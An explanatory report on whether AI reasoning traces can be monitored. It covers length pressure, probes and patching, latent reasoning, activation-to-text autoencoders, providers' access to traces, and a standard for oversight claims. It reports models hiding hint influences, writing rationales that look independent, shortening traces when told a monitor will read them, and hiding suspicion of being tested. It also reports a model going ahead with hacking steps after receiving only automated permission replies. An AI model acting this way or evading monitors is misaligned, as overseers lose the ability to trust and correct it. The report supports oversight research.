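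These results also can't settle the question because the training problems were ordinary competition mathematics without hints, so training never compared an attempt that disclosed a hint with one that didn't. Any loss of disclosure had to come from a general habit of brevity carried over to other tasks. A developer who applied length pressure to prompts full of user preferences, search results and reviewers' comments would be penalising disclosure directly. That could have a larger effect, but testing it would require training data that contains such influences.

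### Larger models and longer tasks

Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained only models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and they trained small sets of added weights while leaving the original weights unchanged. Leading developers train far larger models for much longer, on programming and other work as well as mathematics. A larger model may be able to drop steps that a small model has to keep.

The experiments also leave out long tasks in which a model acts on its own, where undetected misbehaviour could do the most harm. Lewis-Lim and colleagues considered using SHADE-Arena, a benchmark that adds a hidden objective to a complicated assignment, but in preliminary runs even models with 32 billion parameters couldn't complete the assignments reliably enough to test. The reassuring results on sycophancy may not carry over to such tasks, because a user's preference fits into one sentence, while evidence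 of a hidden objective may be scattered over many steps, and rewarding shorter traces could teach the model to omit any of them.

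## Comparing traces with activations inside the model

When a language model processes a token, every layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, which later layers use to compute the next token. If two models write the same trace but reach the answer in different ways, the difference should show up in their activations.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property from a model's activations. For the apple problem, they could record activations just after the model has read the question and train a probe to predict the final answer. If the probe predicts it accurately, the activations contained information about the answer before the trace began.

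In ablation, researchers remove part of a model's activations as it runs, often by replacing that part with its average value, and check whether the output changes.

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. For example, researchers could run the model on the apple problem with 23 apples (answer 9) and again with 33 (answer 19), then copy the activations at one place from the second run into the first. If the first run's answer changes from 9 to 19, that place carries a number the answer depends on.

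A probe reads a model's activations without changing how the model runs, so it can find information that the model never uses. Ablation and patching change the computation, so only they can show that something in the activations affects the answer. But almost any large change can disturb a model, so researchers compare the effect of the chosen change with the effects of random ones.

### Probing a model's analysis of code

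The study in which a jury of language models accepted an impossible memory overflow also examined activations. Li and colleagues had a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model analyse 200 pieces of code. They then fed each analysis back to the model and averaged the activations over up to 256 tokens. Three probes predicted whether the analysis identified a vulnerability, traced the flow of data and assessed whether an attacker could exploit the flaw. The probes had AUCs between 0.84 and 0.98. (AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5.)

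A classifier that saw only which words occurred in the same text did about as well as the probes. The researchers recorded the model's activations while it was reading the analysis, so the probes may have detected only that those words were in its input. The probes' advantage over the text classifier was also no greater on the model's own analyses than on those of a larger DeepSeek model. In 170 of the 200 cases, the text was the explanation that followed the reasoning trace, not the trace itself.

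The ablation is better evidence. This kind of probe measures how far the activations point in one direction. Li and colleagues replaced the activations' component along the vulnerability probe's direction with its average. This changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they did the same for each of five random directions. After the ablation, 13 of the 27 analyses that had identified a vulnerability no longer did.

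The direction therefore seems to affect the answer, but the evidence is weak. In 23 of the 59 cases, the researchers couldn't extract a verdict from both outputs, so it's unknown whether the verdict changed in those cases. The difference from the random directions was also borderline (p = 0.051). Li and colleagues don't claim that the direction controls only the step they named it after.

The jury marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses by three models as incorrect, and did worse than if it had always answered "correct". Two people given the same material agreed moderately with each other (0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but the jury's agreement with either was about 0.15. The test cases over-represent monitor errors by design, so the jury's score doesn't estimate its accuracy on ordinary code. Still, evidence that a stated step has some counterpart inside the model didn't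 make the analysis easier for this jury to judge.

### Looking for the professor's influence

In their other study, Li and colleagues gave the same DeepSeek model 398 exam questions, with and without a statement that a Stanford professor believed a particular wrong answer. In 48 cases, the model switched from the right answer to the professor's. The monitor, which had the answer key, correctly classified all 22 cases in a balanced sample, but an answer-only rule did just as well.

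They then tried to find where in the model the professor's opinion had its effect. They patched activations from the run without the hint into the run with it, and measured how much of the model's original preference for the correct answer returned:

restoration = (patched − hinted) / (original − hinted)

Each term is the margin by which the model scores the correct answer above the hinted one. If the margin is 4 without the hint, −2 with it and 1 after patching, restoration is 3/6 = 0.5. Patching a place that carries the hint's influence should produce more restoration when the hint changed the answer than when it didn't.

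In one of seven tests, the researchers searched six layers and the last 24 input tokens and found places that met this condition. But they had picked those places using the same cases they evaluated them on, and the advantage disappeared on held-out cases. They found no compact mechanism in the other tests either.

The influence may be spread over many parts of the model, or the tests may have been too crude to find it. Restoration measures the model's preference for the next token, which isn't always the answer it writes, and the scores are hard to compare between the two groups. Li and colleagues therefore don't conclude that the traces were unfaithful. In the sample they selected for this analysis, 73% of traces mentioned the professor, but they couldn't check whether those mentions matched how the hint worked. They propose that researchers state which links between computation, trace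 and monitor they have tested and which they have assumed.

### Models that reason without writing

Some models use latent reasoning, which removes the written trace entirely. Instead of generating a word at each reasoning step, they feed their final-layer activations back in as the next input. After a few such steps, they write the answer. An auditor who can't see inside the model can read only that answer.

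Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) tested how much this matters in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* by comparing versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model that either wrote out their reasoning, answered directly, or reasoned latently. The two latent versions were CODI, which learns to match a written-reasoning model's activations just before the answer, and SIM-CoT, which also trains each latent state to correspond to one written step.

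The prompt included a hint such as "I think the answer is 1020", and monitors had to detect whether it had changed the model's answer. The hint was always correct, so a monitor couldn't succeed just by checking for a wrong answer, as in the professor study. Most of the models didn't follow hints reliably at first. CODI's accuracy on mathematics fell from 55.5% to 30.7% when it was given the correct answer. The researchers so fine-tuned all the models to use hints, after which the models' accuracy with a hint was above 93%.

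The table gives the AUC of two trained monitors on datasets held out from training. One read what the model wrote, and the other was a probe on the model's activations at the answer.

| Model | Mathematics, text | Mathematics, probe | Everyday questions, text | Everyday questions, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Written reasoning | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
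| CODI | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.53 |

The probe did better than the text monitor in seven of the eight comparisons. Written reasoning helped most in mathematics, where using the hint often left a contradiction. For example, a model might calculate 50 in its trace but answer 60 because the hint said 60. In the original mathematics dataset, the answer contradicted the last calculation in 79% of the cases where the hint had changed the answer and in 4% of the others. On everyday questions, the model could write a plausible argument for the hinted answer, and a similar mismatch appeared in 26% of the cases where the hint had changed the answer and in 7% of the others.

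Ferreira and colleagues also tried to turn the latent states back into words. For mathematics, projecting the states onto the model's vocabulary often recovered numbers from the calculation, and a monitor trained on this output did about as well as one given written reasoning. For everyday questions, the output was mostly unreadable. The decoder that came with SIM-CoT produced the same uninformative pattern, beginning with "People", for every state.

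The researchers conclude that the task and the level of access matter more than whether the reasoning is written or latent. However, the hint was correct and the fine-tuned models nearly always followed it, so it changed the answer mainly when the model would otherwise have been wrong. A monitor could therefore score well by recognising hard questions, without detecting any use of the hint. This would explain why monitors did so well on the mathematics answers of a model that wrote no reasoning. The results also come from one small model that the researchers had trained to rely on hints.

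### Describing activations in words

A probe can only answer a question that someone thought to ask. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method that writes an open-ended description instead. It has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

1. The verbalizer receives one activation, h, and writes a text of up to about 500 tokens.
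2. The reconstructor receives only that text and produces an estimate of the activation, ĥ.

Training minimises the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared distance between the activation h and its reconstruction ĥ. The researchers report the result as variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always returns the average activation and 1 if every reconstruction is perfect. After initial training on summaries written by Claude, the pair scored 0.3 to 0.4. Training on reconstruction raised the score to between 0.6 and 0.8.

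The text is a bottleneck, like the rationale in a select-then-predict model. The reconstructor can use only the information in the text, but that information may differ from what a person would take the text to mean.

One example is relevant to whether a model has its answer before it writes the steps. Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a tool to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that instead of the tool's result. A separate method that traces influence through the network supported this account.

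The researchers also used edited descriptions to change the model's activations. When Claude was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", they replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description and edited the rest to match. They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between its outputs to the model's activations. In about half the attempts, the model changed its rhyme, usually to "mouse" or "house". This shows that the edited direction affected the output, but not that every statement in the description was true.

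Descriptions can also contain things the trace leaves out. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of Claude's responses had descriptions suggesting that it suspected a test. On seven of those ten, no response expressed this suspicion in words. Nobody can observe what the model represented, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed as expected. It fell or stayed the same when they made the prompts more realistic. But on a blackmail test, the method found less suspicion than the written text contained, partly because it sampled only 50 tokens per response.

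### False claims that cost nothing

These descriptions often contain false details. One description of a text about Korean historical records named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok* as a source, though the text didn't mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims worsened reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to determine whether an individual claim was true. They recommend reading the descriptions for themes and for claims that recur across neighbouring tokens.

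Dingeto (2026) argues in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* that the training objective allows such errors. If the reconstructor produces the same activation whether the text names one king or another, training doesn't favor the right king. Dingeto tested a publicly released verbalizer by changing 1,517 specific claims in its descriptions, one at a time. The descriptions as a whole scored 0.84, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only about 2% of the changes made reconstruction noticeably worse. The true share is probably higher, because the test isn't sensitive. When an activation did contain a topic, a related check recovered it only 28% of the time.

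In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the true description of an activation scored better than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It scored better than fluent versions of itself with one, two or four false claims only 56% to 64% of the time, where chance is 50%. The score is therefore good evidence that a description belongs to a particular activation, but weak evidence that its details are correct.

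The verbalizer and reconstructor can also develop a private code, much as a selector and predictor can encode an answer in the selection. Dingeto found this in all five standard runs on artificial data, where false wording helped the reconstructor. With a separately trained reconstructor, the share of these coded claims that affected reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of a code in their much larger models. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering them or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly.

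More training on reconstruction doesn't reliably fix the problem. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested whether descriptions revealed that a hint had misled a model or that the model had silently made something up. Scores rose early in training, but long training could lower some of them. The paper's extensions, which include reading several layers and tokens together, reduced false claims. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) changed the objective so that a description has to predict the range of activations that would fit it, instead of a single activation. This slowed the growth of false claims during training.

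Dingeto's remedy is to train the model under study to keep chosen facts readable by a simple probe, which can check the description. On a small language model, the probe separated true claims from false ones with an AUC of 0.95, even when an adversary chose the false claims to maximize the reconstruction score. The method works only for facts that the developer chose in advance. It also shows only that the model stores a fact, not that the model uses it. Patching the stored facts barely changed the model's behaviour.

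As written reasoning becomes less informative, developers are nonetheless starting to depend on these tools. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes monitoring activations more urgent. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary defence.

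## What an auditor can conclude from a shortened trace

Probes and translated activations help only people who can look inside a model, and most auditors can't. Li and colleagues distinguish four levels of access, starting with the one closest to the computation:

1. Internal computation: activations and the causal pathways through them.
2. Raw trace: the tokens the model generated before its answer.
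3. Processed trace: a summary, or a filtered or compressed version, that the provider releases in place of the raw trace.
4. User-facing explanation: the account that appears in a product or a report.

Each step towards the user may lose or distort information. A summary can leave out hedging, backtracking and self-correction, which a monitor would need to judge how confident the model was. It can also make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. Li and colleagues argue that this loss occurs, but they experimented only with activations and raw traces and did not measure it.

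A shortened trace is processed if someone pruned it after the model wrote it, but raw if the model itself wrote it short under pressure to be brief.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google release

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not give ordinary customers raw traces, according to their developer documentation. OpenAI and Google provide summaries on request. Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that a different model writes the summaries and that Anthropic's newer models return none by default. Several Claude models may also refuse to repeat their reasoning in the answer. Follow-up questions are therefore less useful to an outsider, since they work best when the monitor can read the new reasoning as well as the reply.

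Customers pay for a model's full reasoning even when they can't read it, so OpenAI and Google report the number of reasoning tokens for each response. If the count is 6,000 and the summary has 300 tokens, the auditor is reading a text 5% as long as the original and can ask the developer for the rest. If the count is also about 300, the model wrote very little reasoning and the auditor has nothing more to request.

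A summary of a model's reasoning can be longer than the answer it explains. In an example from OpenAI's documentation, the model answers that the capital of France is Paris. The summary of its reasoning is more than 70 words long and includes a thought about adding a hint of the city's charm. A customer can't check whether the model's trace contained that thought.

Some outsiders get more than a shortened trace. AWS's *Extended thinking* told customers who wanted the full reasoning of Claude 4 models to contact their account team. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, describes tests by two outside groups that could read its traces. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with the model and could see its traces on two of those days. Apollo could not see the traces of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to compare some results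 with the older GPT-5.5.

The other group, the UK AI Security Institute, gave Astra simulated hacking challenges. The model sometimes asked for permission, received only automated replies and went ahead anyway. In some of these cases, its raw trace showed that it had recognised the replies as automated. A log of its actions would not have shown this.

### Why GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor

OpenAI ran Guan and colleagues' test suite on Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors that read only the trace did worse on Astra than on Sol for most trace lengths. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote shorter traces, including more that were empty or nearly empty. On three tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer traces of equal length.

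It remained on two others, one about destructive actions and one in which a health question came with the patient's own opinion. The added material shifted Astra's answers, but its traces gave what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale". On the health questions, Astra's final answers mentioned the patient's opinion more often than Sol's, so an auditor who read only the trace would have missed that evidence. Even so, monitors that saw everything generally did worse on Astra than on Sol.

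Astra is much better at following instructions about how to write its trace, such as avoiding certain words. Among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, it followed them 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. When told to think about anything except the question, Astra once wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly. In another evaluation, telling the model that a monitor would read its trace could make the trace disproportionately short, so a short trace may sometimes be a response to the audit.

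OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide necessary reasoning inside unrelated text, and expects evasion to be largely limited to tasks that don't require a trace. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) still concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading traces.

The role of length pressure is unclear. OpenAI is fairly confident that it didn't put significant direct pressure on the traces by grading them, but in its analysis it doesn't say whether a limit or penalty on length contributed. In 2025, it warned that limits on time or tokens give models an incentive to reason less. The decline in monitorability seems to be recent, since thezvi writes in *GPT 5.5* that the model's monitorability was mostly similar to that of earlier models.

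### Rationale failures and their counterparts in traces

The predictor in a select-then-predict model sees only the selected words, so the model may encode its answer in which words it selects. A reasoning model can reach an easy answer without passing it through the trace, so training is less likely to teach it to encode the answer there.

The risk is greater on hard tasks, where the model has to write intermediate results in the trace and pressure to be brief encourages shorthand. The closest experimental example is the models that avoided a penalty on words by switching to Chinese, although anyone who reads Chinese could still follow their traces.

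The omitted branching factor more closely resembles the hospital example, in which the selector used troponin to choose which scan to pass on and left troponin out of the rationale. A loan model might apply a stricter test of savings to applicants from certain postcodes, then write only about savings, and every sentence in the trace could still be true. The trace is an even less reliable record than the rationale, because troponin could affect the prediction only through the choice of scan, whereas the postcode can also affect the loan decision directly.

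A model can also write its trace after it has already made its decision, much as the selector classified a film review by the word "Iran" and then passed on "disappointed". Claude appeared to do this when it worked out 491 in advance and ignored the tool's answer. A language model can only decide early if the problem is easy enough, because a long enough calculation forces it to do some of the work in its trace. Rationale models have no such limit, since designers can make the selector powerful enough to always decide first. A current language model could probably make a loan decision based on a few figures without writing a trace.

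A reasoning trace of any length cannot prove that a model did not use part of its prompt, whereas the mask in a sparse rationale can prove that the predictor never received a particular word.

### The evidential-chain standard

Li and colleagues propose that anyone who makes a claim about oversight should attach a licensing statement, meaning a short account of what the evidence allows them to conclude. It has three parts:

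- the property claimed, such as faithfulness or monitorability, with its definition and scope;
- the level of access and the material examined;
- the chain of links that the claim needs, from the model to the trace, from the trace to the output, and from both to the monitor's verdict.

The person making the claim marks each link as supported by a test, unsupported after a test, or assumed. If all the links are supported, the conclusion is licensed. If any link is unsupported, the conclusion is unlicensed. Otherwise, it is conditionally licensed, and the statement should include a way to test the assumed links.

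The paper applies this to its own study of the professor's hint, using the example of a university that audits a tutoring assistant. The study's monitor classified all 22 cases correctly, so the university may use it to flag influenced answers in similar cases. The sample is small, however, and the result is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 84.6%. The activation tests didn't establish that the traces reflect the computation, so they don't justify showing students a trace as an account of how the assistant reached its answer. That conclusion is conditional because nobody has tested whether the answer depends on the stated reasoning.

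Under these rules, an auditor could get a better label by testing less, because an inconclusive test counts as unsupported and blocks the conclusion, while running no test leaves it conditionally licensed. Readers should give a conditionally licensed conclusion little weight until someone has run the missing tests.

### A loan decision and a postcode

Suppose an auditor writes, "This 300-token trace shows that the loan decision did not depend on postcode." The raw trace cites income and existing debt but never mentions the postcode, which was in the prompt. The auditor is claiming that the decision would have been the same with a different postcode. Inferring this from the trace requires three links.

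| Link | Status | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Model to trace: the trace would mention the postcode if it mattered | Assumed | Find cases where changing the postcode changes the decision, and count how many traces mention it |
| Trace to output: the decision follows from the stated reasons | Assumed | Change the income figure in the trace and see whether the decision changes |
| Trace and output to auditor: the auditor would notice the postcode's influence, even in a phrase like "high-risk area" | Assumed | Have the auditor judge a mixed set of cases with known answers |

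At best, the claim is justified only under certain conditions. If the 300 tokens are a provider's summary, the claim also needs a fourth link, from the raw trace to the summary, because the summarising model might have left out the postcode.

Even good test results would leave some doubt. Suppose the postcode matters in 100 of 1,000 decisions, and the trace mentions it in 60 of those 100 and in none of the others. Of the 940 traces that don't mention it, 40 (4.3%) come from decisions where it mattered. If the model disclosed the influence only 25% of the time, the rate Chen, Benton and colleagues reported for hints given to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the figure would be 75 out of 975, or 7.7%. The risk was 10% before the auditor read the trace, so they would learn very little from a trace that doesn't mention the postcode.

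The auditor can test whether the decision depends on postcode by running the same application many times with different postcodes, which is a better test than reading the trace. If the model approves the application 18 times out of 20 with one postcode and 10 out of 20 with another, the decision depends on postcode, whatever the traces contain. Similar approval rates would be evidence against this for that applicant and those postcodes, although 20 runs per postcode could easily miss a difference of 10 percentage points. The trace alone shows only that the model gave income and debt as its reasons.

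### Checks before relying on a short trace

Starting in 2028, Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. An annual auditor will mostly examine decisions that models have already made, so the developer has to keep the raw traces for the auditor to examine. Anthropic also returns an encrypted copy of the full reasoning with each response so that the model can continue a conversation. A customer could store this copy, and an auditor might then ask Anthropic to decrypt it, though Anthropic doesn't offer this in its documentation.

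The developer should keep a version of the model from before length pressure was applied and run both versions on the same prompts. Emmons and colleagues published a prompt that any capable language model can use to rate the legibility and coverage of traces, so that developers can track how design decisions affect them. They checked that the ratings responded when they deliberately degraded traces, but they recommend using the prompt only alongside tests of models that try to evade a monitor.

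OpenAI's comparison of Astra and Sol shows why the report should give results both at each model's usual length and at matched lengths. Matching lengths helps show whether a model has become less candid or only briefer. But people who use Astra at medium effort get its usual short traces, and Astra scored lower than Sol on almost every test at that setting.

The report should also compare the traces' length with the earlier version's. The auditor also needs the share of traces that are empty or nearly empty, because an average doesn't show how many there are.

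An auditor should test a model with known influences that resemble the one in question. A model whose trace mentions a professor's suggestion may still omit the influence of a postcode. The test also needs enough cases where the influence changed the answer. OpenAI doesn't report results from this kind of test when fewer than 10% of cases show a detectable effect, because so few cases provide little evidence about disclosure. Even if 50 answers change and all 50 traces disclose why, the true rate of omission could still be about 6%. The auditor should also run the test with a monitor that sees only the prompt and answer, to find out whether the trace adds anything.

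The cheapest check is to repeat each question, which would catch the kind of inconsistency that L1 training caused in the diabetes task.

### Whether to preserve long traces

Korbak and colleagues want developers to treat monitorability as part of a model's safety. They recommend that developers agree on standard evaluations, publish the results in system cards and consider them when deciding whether to train or deploy a model. If monitorability falls during training, a developer could go back to an earlier version of the model. They say a length penalty might cause a model to skip important reasoning steps.

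Korbak and colleagues argue that a model may reason in writing because the task is too hard otherwise, or only because it tends to. Pressure to shorten traces mainly threatens the reasoning a model writes out of tendency, which includes disclosures of influences like a postcode. Monitoring should be more reliable when a task requires written reasoning, but they acknowledge that some dangerous actions may require little reasoning.

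They don't think traces should be preserved in every case. A developer might reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability in exchange for a large improvement in a model's behaviour, and a firm commitment to traces in their current form could rule out better safety methods. They also make no recommendation on whether users should see raw traces. Users who saw them could report problems, but developers might then train the traces to look safe.

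The case for shortening traces is that long ones are expensive and slow, and that in experiments some models' traces became much shorter without losing predictive value. Shorter traces also cost less to monitor, which matters because OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's tool use at what it describes as significant computing cost. If tests show that monitors still catch what they need to in shorter traces, there is little reason to keep the longer ones.

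That condition is hard to verify because tests cover only the influences that someone thought to plant. The efficiency argument for shortening traces is strongest where people can check the answer, as with a calculation or a program with thorough tests. It is weaker for a loan decision or a diagnosis, where a reader needs to know why the model gave its answer and training may have discouraged the one sentence that gives the reason.

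OpenAI released Astra despite the decline, citing evaluations in which the model respected security and safety restrictions more often than Sol. But evaluations are harder to interpret when traces reveal less. In Apollo's tests, Astra's traces showed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one high-effort setting and 50.6% at the highest. Because awareness was so common and testing time so short, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence that the model was well aligned. A model that stopped writing down its suspicions of being tested would look better on this measure even if it were just as aware. OpenAI has promised not to accept further loss of monitoring beyond a limit without new ways to demonstrate alignment, but the system card doesn't specify the limit.
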